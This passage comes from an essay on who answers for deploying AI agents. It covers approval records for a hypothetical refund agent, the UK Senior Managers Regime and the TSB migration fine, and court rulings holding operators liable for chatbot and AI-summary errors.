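This record is closer than a federal authorization to what someone signing off on an agent needs, because it lists actions as well as weaknesses. But the playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and it gives no figures on whether companies that use the record have fewer failures. Capgemini also stands to gain if companies decide they need help with seven-part records. The record can cover only agents that somebody reports. The auditors found that OPM had no complete inventory of its own servers, and a company whose employees can build agents from templates could lose track of its agents even faster. Under the playbook, an agent built by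 an employee needs a record once it starts to work across teams, connect to company systems or take consequential actions.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum on US federal agencies' use of AI that replaced one from 2024. It covers AI in general, not just agents, and its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agent that decided benefit claims would probably qualify. The agency has to test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system for that purpose.

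An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but only in writing and for a specific system. The officer has to find that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OPM's blanket extension of 2015 would not have qualified, since it covered every expiring system at once and was not based on an assessment of any of them. The agency must also track its waivers, publish a summary, and report them to the budget office, so someone outside the agency knows about each exception.

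The table compares what each approach asks an organization to name, limit and record.

| Guidance | Who is named | What it limits | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Authorizing official | Conditions of use and duration | Test findings, planned fixes, signed decision |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A clinical safety officer on each side | Risks to patients in a given setting | Two hazard logs and two safety cases |
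| Singapore's framework | People responsible for the agent | Tools, data, autonomy, steps needing human approval | Risk assessment and test results |
| World Economic Forum | Deployment owner and risk owner | Permitted actions and spending | Seven-part record with every material change |
| M-25-21 | Chief AI officer, for waivers | High-impact uses that miss the minimum practices | Impact assessment and reasons for any waiver |

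### An acceptance record for the refund agent

An organization can follow a procedure like these and still end up with a record that contains almost no detail about the risk it accepted. In the IRS's template letter, *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, the official declares that the risk of operating the application "is acceptable". The standard wording includes no figure or particular weakness, because those details are in the supporting package. Months later, a manager who wants to know what the organization agreed to may have only the letter at hand.

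The operations director at the invented retailer could have signed something more informative that still fitted on one page:

| Line | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests from the retailer's customers and pay the ones it approves |
| Permission scope | Read order records, write to customers, issue refunds of up to $200 each. No other tool, data or action |
| Measured error | 0.5% of decisions wrong, at an average loss of $60. Tests covered refund decisions only |
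| Expected monthly loss | $12,000 at 40,000 requests |
| Worst credible loss | $300,000, from a fault over a three-day weekend |
| Safeguards | The payment system blocks any refund above $200 and stops all the agent's refunds at $100,000 a day |
| Stop authority | The duty manager can switch the agent off without asking anyone. The team tests the switch every month |
| Conditions | Staff recheck 4,000 decisions a month, and more than 30 errors reopens the approval. So does any new tool or permission, which stays off until the director signs again |
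| Expiry | Six months after launch |
| Signer | The operations director, by name, with the date |

The worst credible loss is the most the agent could pay out before anyone noticed a fault. It handles about 1,333 requests a day. If a fault made it pay the full $200 on every request, the organization would lose about $267,000 a day, or $800,000 over an unmonitored three-day weekend. The daily cap reduces the weekend loss to $300,000, as long as the payment system enforces it.

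The cap shouldn't interfere with normal business. If the average request were for $60 and the agent paid them all, it would spend $80,000 a day. When requests tripled after Christmas, the agent would reach the cap before the day was half over. Customers would have to wait, but the director would find out that volume had risen.

The threshold of 30 errors is midway between the 20 expected at the accepted error rate and the 40 expected if the rate doubled. At the accepted rate, the count would exceed 30 by chance about once in six years of monthly checks. A monthly check would miss a doubling about 6% of the time. At two minutes per decision, the checking takes about 133 hours a month, which is most of one employee's working time. The retailer should subtract the cost of this labor from the savings it expects from the agent.

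Most of the record would not stop the engineer from adding the account-closing power three weeks after launch. The refund error rate stays at 0.5%, so the monthly recheck finds nothing unusual. Closing an account doesn't pay anyone a refund, so the daily cap doesn't apply. The approval has more than five months left. Even the purpose line is debatable, since an engineer could reasonably think that catching fraudsters is part of handling refunds.

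The permission scope ends with "No other tool, data or action" and doesn't list account closing, so the condition on new permissions requires the director to sign again. If the scope had only described the agent as "connected to customer service systems", the change would not have required a new signature.

Even so, the engineer could miss that line unless the record also set the agent's credentials, as the approval at Terminal 3 does. The director might still have agreed to the account closures, perhaps without asking for tests, but the retailer would then know who made that decision and what evidence the director had seen.

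A record like this is also evidence that the company thought about the risks before anything went wrong. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recommends being able to show this evidence to a regulator.

### Risks to people who never agreed

The director's signature commits the retailer but no one outside the company. Staff have to follow the conditions, the retailer has to cover the expected losses from its budget, and it can't easily disown a refund agent that worked within the terms of the approval.

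The $12,000 line combines the retailer's losses with its customers' losses. In some of its 200 monthly errors, the agent pays refunds to people who shouldn't get them, and the retailer loses money. In others, it refuses refunds to people who should. If the errors divide evenly, about 100 customers a month lose $60 each, so customers bear $6,000 of the loss that the director accepted. The record would be clearer if it showed the two amounts separately.

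Federal authorizations have the same problem on a larger scale. NIST has the authorizing official judge whether the risk is acceptable to the agency and also to "individuals, other organizations, or the Nation". The 22.1 million people affected by the OPM breaches had no part in any such judgement. Government has a partial defence because its officials answer to elected politicians, as Esser's testimony to Congress showed, whereas the retailer's director answers to a company that benefits from the agent.

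Demanding every customer's consent would be unreasonable. Shops don't ask customers before hiring a clerk who may wrongly refuse a refund, and a careful clerk might make more mistakes than the agent does. But the lack of consent is a reason to give outsiders some protection in the approval itself. NHS hazard logs include harm to patients, who have no vote on the software, and M-25-21 requires a way to appeal for people affected by high-impact AI. The retailer could promise in its approval that a member of staff will review any refusal or account closure within two days if the customer asks. With that promise in place, many of the 3,000 honest customers would have had their accounts back within the week, and a sudden rise in appeals would have given the duty manager a reason to switch the agent off.

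## What the person who signs answers for

An employee who approves an agent in good faith rarely has to compensate the people the agent harms. Employers generally have to pay for harm their staff cause while doing their jobs, and a claimant would rather sue an insured company than a manager with less money. If somebody does sue the manager, the company often covers the cost. In the invented retailer's case, the 3,000 honest customers would claim their $1.8 million from the company. The operations director who signed might lose a bonus or, at worst, the job.

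Those are consequences in Bovens's sense, but the employer decides whether to impose them, and an employer that wanted the launch may prefer not to investigate closely. A few legal regimes add an outside forum that can question and punish the individual. The most developed is British and covers banks and other financial firms. It wouldn't apply to an ordinary retailer, but it has produced an unusually detailed decision against someone who vouched for a supplier's technology.

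### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The regime began in 2016, when confidence in the oversight of British finance was low after the financial crisis, according to the UK Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). It addresses the problem of many hands in advance by requiring a statement of responsibilities for everyone in a designated senior role, listing the parts of the business they answer for. After a failure, the regulator can look up who was in charge of the area instead of working it out from old emails.

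The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds on which a regulator can act against a senior manager. The first is the duty of responsibility, under which the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The second is a breach of the conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and within the regulators' rules. Either can lead to a fine or a ban.

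Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before the regime started. The regulator now has to prove that they acted unreasonably. According to the law firm Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, the test is objective and compares the manager's conduct with what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. A manager who asked sensible questions and got convincing but false answers may have a good defence, but one who sincerely believed that no questions were necessary may not.

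This accountability doesn't depend on who signed the approval form. A senior manager may have to answer for an agent that someone three levels below them approved, and signing the form doesn't make a project manager a senior manager.

The government plans to remove from legislation the requirements for statements of responsibilities, according to Mondaq's *Streamlining senior manager accountability*. If firms stopped keeping these statements, regulators would have to go back to the emails to establish who was responsible.

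### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid the next year and wanted to move TSB onto Sabadell's technology. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would build and run the new platform. Carlos Abarca had been chief executive of one of them before he became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. His responsibilities at TSB included the relationship with SABIS.

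The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness, describes what happened next. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, none of which had a contract with TSB. Some services, including the mobile app and cash machines, moved to the new platform early and had problems. In October 2017, a report that Abarca helped write found that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. TSB didn't formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the full migration.

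On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca that some tests were unfinished but that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. Three of the four suppliers it considered critical had confirmed in writing that they were prepared. SABIS had asked for those confirmations only the day before. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

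TSB's executives each had to attest that their departments were ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's, dated 17 April, had an extra paragraph. In it, Abarca wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations, and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memo recommending that the move go ahead, but its papers didn't include the letter from SABIS.

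TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred correctly, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and so did technology in branches. The bank couldn't realistically go back to the old platform. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully.

The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter, which was partly a statement of good intentions. He knew that tests were outstanding, but before he signed he didn't ask SABIS for an updated letter or for further formal assurance from the critical suppliers. He didn't check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. He also should have made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems. The PRA's guidance was that managers in his position "cannot outsource their responsibilities". The suppliers' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing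 rules, but that was no defence, because somebody at TSB still had to supervise the work.

The PRA didn't find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017. It set his penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then took off 30% because he settled early. He was left with a fine of £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay. TSB paid combined penalties of £48.65 million to the PRA and the FCA, according to the Bank of England, and £32.7 million in redress to customers, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

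Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The notice also doesn't show that better questions would have prevented the failure. The direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, so it might have reported in an updated letter that everything was fine. The PRA had to show that Abarca's checking was unreasonable and contributed to the bank's failings, which is easier than showing that one more question would have prevented the failure.

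### Approving an agent on a vendor's word

Anyone who signs off on a rented agent is in a similar position to Abarca. The vendor corresponds to SABIS, and the model developer to the suppliers behind it. The operator often has no contract with the developer and learns about the model through the vendor. Abarca's case suggests questions that the invented retailer's director could have put to the vendor:

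| What happened at TSB | Question for the agent's vendor |
|---|---|
| SABIS predicted that unfinished tests would go well | Which tests have you finished, on which model version, and what failed? |
| SABIS passed on its suppliers' assurances | What did the model developer tell you, and how did you check it? |
| TSB didn't reassess SABIS after the early problems | What has gone wrong in pilots or for other customers, and what did you change? |
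| Abarca relied on a letter that was 12 days old | Will you confirm these answers again just before launch? |
| The board saw a paragraph instead of the letter | May we attach your answers to the approval? |

Abarca had advantages that most signers lack. The supplier belonged to the same corporate group, he had helped run it, and TSB's consultants produced more than 40 reports on the migration. A retailer renting an agent from a large vendor may get only marketing material in reply to its questions. It can still run its own tests, give the agent fewer permissions at first, or choose another product. If the vendor won't answer, the director should record that in the approval, because a missing answer is part of the residual risk.

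### Applying the regime to AI agents

British regulators have said repeatedly that these duties cover agents. In December 2025, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use the Senior Managers Regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agentic AI, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Her colleague David Geale said individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers. A parliamentary committee published his remark in January 2026, and *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), by the software vendor Aveni, quotes it. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

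The FCA's guidance of October 2026 gave examples of good and poor practice, with governance and accountability as one of its three themes (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). It also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The PRA had used much the same word about Abarca. The lawyer David Rundle argued that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

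A month later, the FCA published expectations specifically for agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even when a third party supplies the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls will manage those risks in real time and under stress. These expectations are more specific than "reasonable steps", but a manager still can't tell from them how many tests are enough.

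The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, explains why it is hard to define what the person who signs answers for. It describes five roles for people working with AI, according to the law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). They range from an operator, whom the AI helps on request, to an observer, who only monitors while the AI carries out approved actions. An approver, between the two, signs off on key steps. The regime works well where AI supports human decisions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), but the review questioned how it should apply as systems become more autonomous. The law firm CMS's *The Mills Review* calls the meaning of "reasonable steps" for senior managers an open question.

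It seems clear that the manager who signs answers for the agent's limits and monitoring, though no regulator could reasonably fault them for missing one bad refund among 40,000 decisions a month. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes from the review that governance has to include continuous tracking of drift and outliers as well as validation at deployment. On that view, a manager who signs a careful approval and never looks at the agent again hasn't taken reasonable steps.

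### Oversight and certification in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. Its main rules on personal accountability protect companies and their investors, so they only indirectly help customers harmed by an agent.

Directors of Delaware corporations, which include many large US companies, have a duty of oversight named after *Caremark*, a 1996 court decision. A director breaches it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or by consciously ignoring risks reported through it. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

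These claims are hard to win because the plaintiff must prove bad faith. Directors who set up a sensible reporting system and missed a problem aren't liable, even if the loss was enormous. But in 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. A board might face a similar claim if its company depended on AI agents to deal with customers and it never asked for a report on them.

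In January 2023, a Delaware court held that officers also owe this duty, in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources about sexual harassment at the company. An officer usually answers for a narrower area than the board does, and has to report warning signs in that area to superiors. If the invented retailer were a Delaware company and its operations director an officer, the director wouldn't breach the duty by approving the agent on a test report that turned out to be incomplete, but might breach it by seeing hundreds of complaints about closed accounts and deliberately telling nobody.

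After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to sign a certification of its financial reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful. The Act covers an agent only where it affects a company's reporting, for instance by posting entries in the accounts. Congress could require a similar certificate for agents, but evidence that certificates improve conduct is hard to find.

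### The SolarWinds case

In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, after a large Russian cyberattack. *SEC Enforcement* (2025) notes that charging a security chief was unusual. The SEC alleged that the company had misled investors about its security. It also argued that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls. That argument would have let the SEC act against poor security even where nobody had misled an investor.

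In July 2024, a judge threw out most of the case, including the accounting theory. Narrow fraud claims against Brown over certain security disclosures remained, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), it dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion". The defendants agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to the law firm Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*.

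The surviving claims concerned what investors had heard about the company's security, so they are a poor precedent for punishing someone who approves an unsafe system and says nothing in public. But the case still worried security chiefs. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would use honest internal risk assessments against those who produced them and discourage people from writing down weaknesses.

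Discouraging people from recording what is wrong with an agent would be bad for approvals, which depend on those records. The British approach gives a signer more reason to keep them, since evidence that the signer asked questions and got answers helps show that they took reasonable steps. Even in the US, a frank internal assessment is most dangerous when the company tells investors something rosier, and the better remedy is to correct the public statement.

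### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead puts the duty on the operator. For high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, Article 26 requires the operator to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that those people can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, override its output and stop it.

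The Act doesn't set a fine for the employee who watches the screen and misses an error. If an employer assigns an untrained assistant to oversee a hiring agent and gives the assistant no power to stop it, the employer is in breach. This protects the assistant, but it also means the Act doesn't single out the executive who chose the arrangement.

The overseer is also often a different person from the signer. An executive might approve the hiring agent, then leave a recruiter to supervise it. The Act's requirements for the recruiter would make just as much sense for the executive.

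### Does personal accountability lead to better decisions?

The argument for holding signers personally to account is that the people who approve an agent often gain from it while others bear the risk. At the invented retailer, customers bear about $6,000 of the expected monthly loss and the director bears none. A fine on the company would do little to change this, because shareholders would pay it. If the director could face a personal fine, or a public finding like the one against Abarca, they would have more reason to ask the vendor an awkward question. Regulation Tomorrow similarly describes the Senior Managers Regime as a possible safeguard against firms that pursue growth through AI without adequate oversight.

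This assumes that the signer can act on the extra motivation. Some can't refuse. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, a middle manager who withholds a signature may just be replaced by someone who signs. Others lack information, because the vendor won't share its test results or nobody outside the model developer understands why the model fails. Critics of the British regime say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect them to understand it. That is fair if it means knowing what an agent can do and how often it goes wrong, but nobody could meet a standard that required explaining each of the model's choices.

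Time is a problem too. At two minutes a page, TSB's 972-page memo would take more than 32 hours to read. It was dated four days before the board considered it, so a board member who got it that day would have had to read eight hours a day. This helps explain why the board relied on one executive's paragraph about SABIS.

Personal accountability may also drive away the people best qualified to sign. Someone who understands how agents fail may decline to sign for one and leave the decision to a colleague who understands the risks less well. People who turn down a role seldom record why, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. Those who accept may protect themselves by adding long caveats to their approvals, or by refusing useful agents because a refusal is unlikely to lead to an investigation.

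These objections are strongest against punishing whoever's name is on the form and weaker against the British test, which depends on what the person knew and could have done. But a regulator applies that test with hindsight, when the unfinished tests and early problems look much more ominous than they did at the time.

### When it is fair to hold a signer to account

A signer should answer for a deployment if they had the knowledge to judge it, the power to refuse it, and the resources to check what others told them. The UK Financial Conduct Authority takes a partly similar approach in its guidance on misconduct such as bullying, where managers' accountability depends on their knowledge and authority, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Finalises Guidance On NFM In Financial Services*.

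Signers must answer for what they could have found out by asking, as well as for what they knew. Otherwise they could avoid blame by reading nothing about the agent they approve. Abarca knew that tests were unfinished and that early services had gone wrong, so it was fair to expect him to ask more questions. It would be less fair to blame a signer whose vendor knew of a fault in the agent and concealed it with a convincing test report.

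The person who signs must be able to refuse in practice. A company can make this possible by letting a refusal stand unless someone more senior signs instead, which would also make that person accountable for the risk. It shouldn't tie the signer's bonus to the launch date. Abarca seems to have been able to refuse, since he had helped to delay the same migration a few months earlier.

Resources are the easiest of the three to overlook. A director who is responsible for 50 agents and has no testers can do little more than read vendors' letters. In that case, the company should provide testers, approve fewer agents, or accept that much of the blame for poor checking belongs to whoever set the budget.

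The director of the hypothetical retailer meets all three conditions for the refund decisions. The director saw the error rate, could have refused to sign, and had a team that could run more tests. If the agent had made refund errors at twice the expected rate and nobody had noticed for months, the director would have to answer for it.

The account closures are different because the director never saw the engineer's request and had no chance to refuse it. The director should still have to explain why the agent could be given a new power without another signature, but whoever put tool access on the list of standard changes has more to explain.

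## When the operator is liable to people outside

Courts in the mainframe era were already rejecting the argument that a company isn't liable for what its computer did. The invented retailer may be tempted to make a similar argument when the 3,000 customers who lost their accounts claim their money, because the agent closed those accounts and no employee did.

### An insurer and its computer

Alfred Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to his local State Farm agent and told him about the accident. The agent forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or when the payment arrived.

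By Monday, State Farm's claims staff knew all the facts and doubted that the policy covered Bockhorst. Nobody had given the computer that information, so it reinstated his policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed him the reinstatement notice and took more than a month to tell him he had no coverage.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that the reinstatement was the unavoidable output of a computer and that the company had never chosen to give up its right to refuse the policyholder. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It reasoned that a computer follows the directions people give it, and that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court required State Farm to honor the policy.

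The judges also treated State Farm as knowing about the accident because its claims staff knew, even if the department running the computer found out too late. On that reasoning, if the invented retailer's support team hears 50 complaints about closed accounts on Monday, the retailer knows about the problem on Monday, even if nobody has told the operations director.

*Bockhorst* has limited reach because it applied Kansas contract law to an insurance policy, and the judges could point to specific human mistakes, such as the missing note about the accident. An AI agent can close an honest customer's account even though every employee entered the right data. Holding the operator responsible then requires a reason that doesn't depend on finding an employee's mistake.

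### A chatbot's wrong advice

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund. The airline didn't grant it, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

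Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this argument remarkable and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

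Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, because the chatbot was wrong and the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

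The decision is better known than its legal authority warrants. Business Law Today points out that it didn't come from a court. Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline, so nobody tested the argument very hard. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Still, Rivers, who decided the case, never had to ask who had built the chatbot. A customer's claim against a retailer that rents its agent would probably work the same way.

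### Google's AI summaries in German courts

In Germany, Google sometimes places an AI-written summary above its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, among other things. It also linked the publisher to dubious companies, although none of the web pages it cited did so.

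The publisher complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The publisher filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the reasoning was unusual because German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to the harm done by pages it lists, so it has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead treated Google as the direct source, because the summary was a new text with its own structure, advice and claims. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

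Google argued that sensible users know to check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that anyone who publishes false statements remains liable even if readers could have disproved them, and that a summary wouldn't be much use if nobody could rely on it without reading every source. They also worried that the accused publisher would have nobody to sue if Google weren't liable, since the owners of the cited pages had never made the accusations.

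The ruling is an interim injunction, so Google didn't have to pay damages. German law allows such an order without proof of fault. The judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different statutes, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark case over summaries that had named cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the two decisions on the grounds that the Berlin summaries stayed close to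 the search results and linked every statement to one, while the Munich summary made claims of its own. An agent that closes an account is even further from the Berlin summaries than the Munich summary was, because its action isn't based on any third party's content.

The Munich reasoning fits a company that rents its AI less neatly than it fits Google, which built the AI it operates. The hypothetical retailer can't alter the model, but it chose to put the agent in front of customers, and it controls the agent's tools and instructions.

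### California's statute and the FTC's position

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed it in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

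The statute doesn't create a new claim, so a customer still has to prove a case under existing law, such as the general California rule, quoted in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a company can still defend itself with evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and other parties' share of the fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

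Lawyers will probably test how narrow AB 316 is. It bars the retailer's lawyer from arguing that the agent decided by itself to treat holiday shoppers as fraudsters, but it allows evidence that no reasonable company could have foreseen the agent doing so. A jury might hear almost the same facts either way. But the foreseeability argument also raises the question of what the retailer did to find out how the agent might behave, and the retailer had tested only refunds.

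Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports his view that when a person directs a tool and the tool does the job, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also objected to companies describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as a way to escape liability.

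Ferguson is skeptical of regulating AI. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later dropped the order under his leadership. He thinks the FTC should wait for real harm and then hold companies to existing laws.

Ferguson's remarks aren't a rule, and the FTC's main statute, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, gives customers no right to sue. But he also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which suggests what the agency would look for. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs of who authorized a task, which permissions they granted and which limits applied, and he calls this a de facto federal standard. One remark is weak support for that conclusion, but an investigator would probably want those logs, and an operator would have trouble explaining an approval record that doesn't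 match its agent's actual permissions.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Many customers can rely on ordinary contract law, without any legal theory specific to AI. If a retailer's terms of sale promise a refund within 30 days, the retailer owes the refund even if a clerk, web form or AI agent refuses it. The customer generally doesn't have to prove that the retailer was careless. The terms can limit what the customer recovers. Air Canada tried to rely on its own terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

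Some people harmed by an AI agent have no contract with its operator, or lose more than their contract covers. In these cases, lawyers often turn to the rules on employees and human representatives. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that employs a writer is liable for the writer's false statements, and a company whose representative signs a contract has to honor it. If a company could avoid these obligations by replacing those people with software, it would have a reason to do so even when the software did the job worse.

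The law of agency covers a representative who acts for someone else, called the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who sends a representative to mail a document overnight and allows up to $100. That instruction gives the representative actual authority. Because the principal didn't name a carrier, the representative also has implied authority to choose a reasonable one, such as a reliable service at $95. If the representative spends $150, the representative may have to pay the extra $50.

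An AI agent's instructions leave similar gaps. The retailer's approval lets the agent issue refunds of up to $200, but somebody has to decide whether that covers postage. Treating the approval as a grant of authority helps settle such questions inside the company.

Outsiders can't see the approval, and agency law protects them with a separate rule. A representative has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative may act for the principal. Suppose the refund agent, working under the retailer's name on its website, promises a customer a full refund for a broken $350 lamp. The customer can't know about the $200 ceiling. If a clerk had made that promise, the retailer would probably have to keep it. But a customer who talked the agent into a $50,000 refund for a pair of socks couldn't reasonably have believed that the agent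 had authority to grant it.

The limit in the director's sign-off therefore does little to protect the retailer from outsiders' claims unless the retailer also enforces it in the payment system or tells customers about it. Even a cap in the payment system stops only the payment, so the agent can still promise a customer more than the limit.

The comparison between AI agents and human representatives is also imperfect. Riedl and Desai note that human representatives agree to the job and face penalties if they misbehave, which gives them a reason to stay within their authority. Software can't owe money, so the loss stays with the operator unless a contract moves it to the vendor.

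The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, took this view in a January 2026 consultation draft on AI harms. AI has no legal personality under English law, so it can't be liable itself, and nobody can be liable as its employer.

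That difference could cost customers money. If a clerk carelessly closes an honest customer's account and would be liable for the resulting loss, the retailer has to pay even if it hired and trained the clerk well. If an agent makes the same mistake, a court that doesn't treat the agent's act as the retailer's own may require the customer to prove that the retailer itself was careless. Schneier's worry about incentives is strongest in cases like this.

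### Negligence and the cost of a safeguard

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The customer has to show that the operator owed a duty of care and caused the loss by falling short of it. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses to people who had no particular relationship with the defendant. Moffatt was a customer of the airline, so the duty was easy to establish.

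Most disputes about an agent would turn on whether the operator took enough care. A famous way to think about this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

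*B* < *P* × *L*

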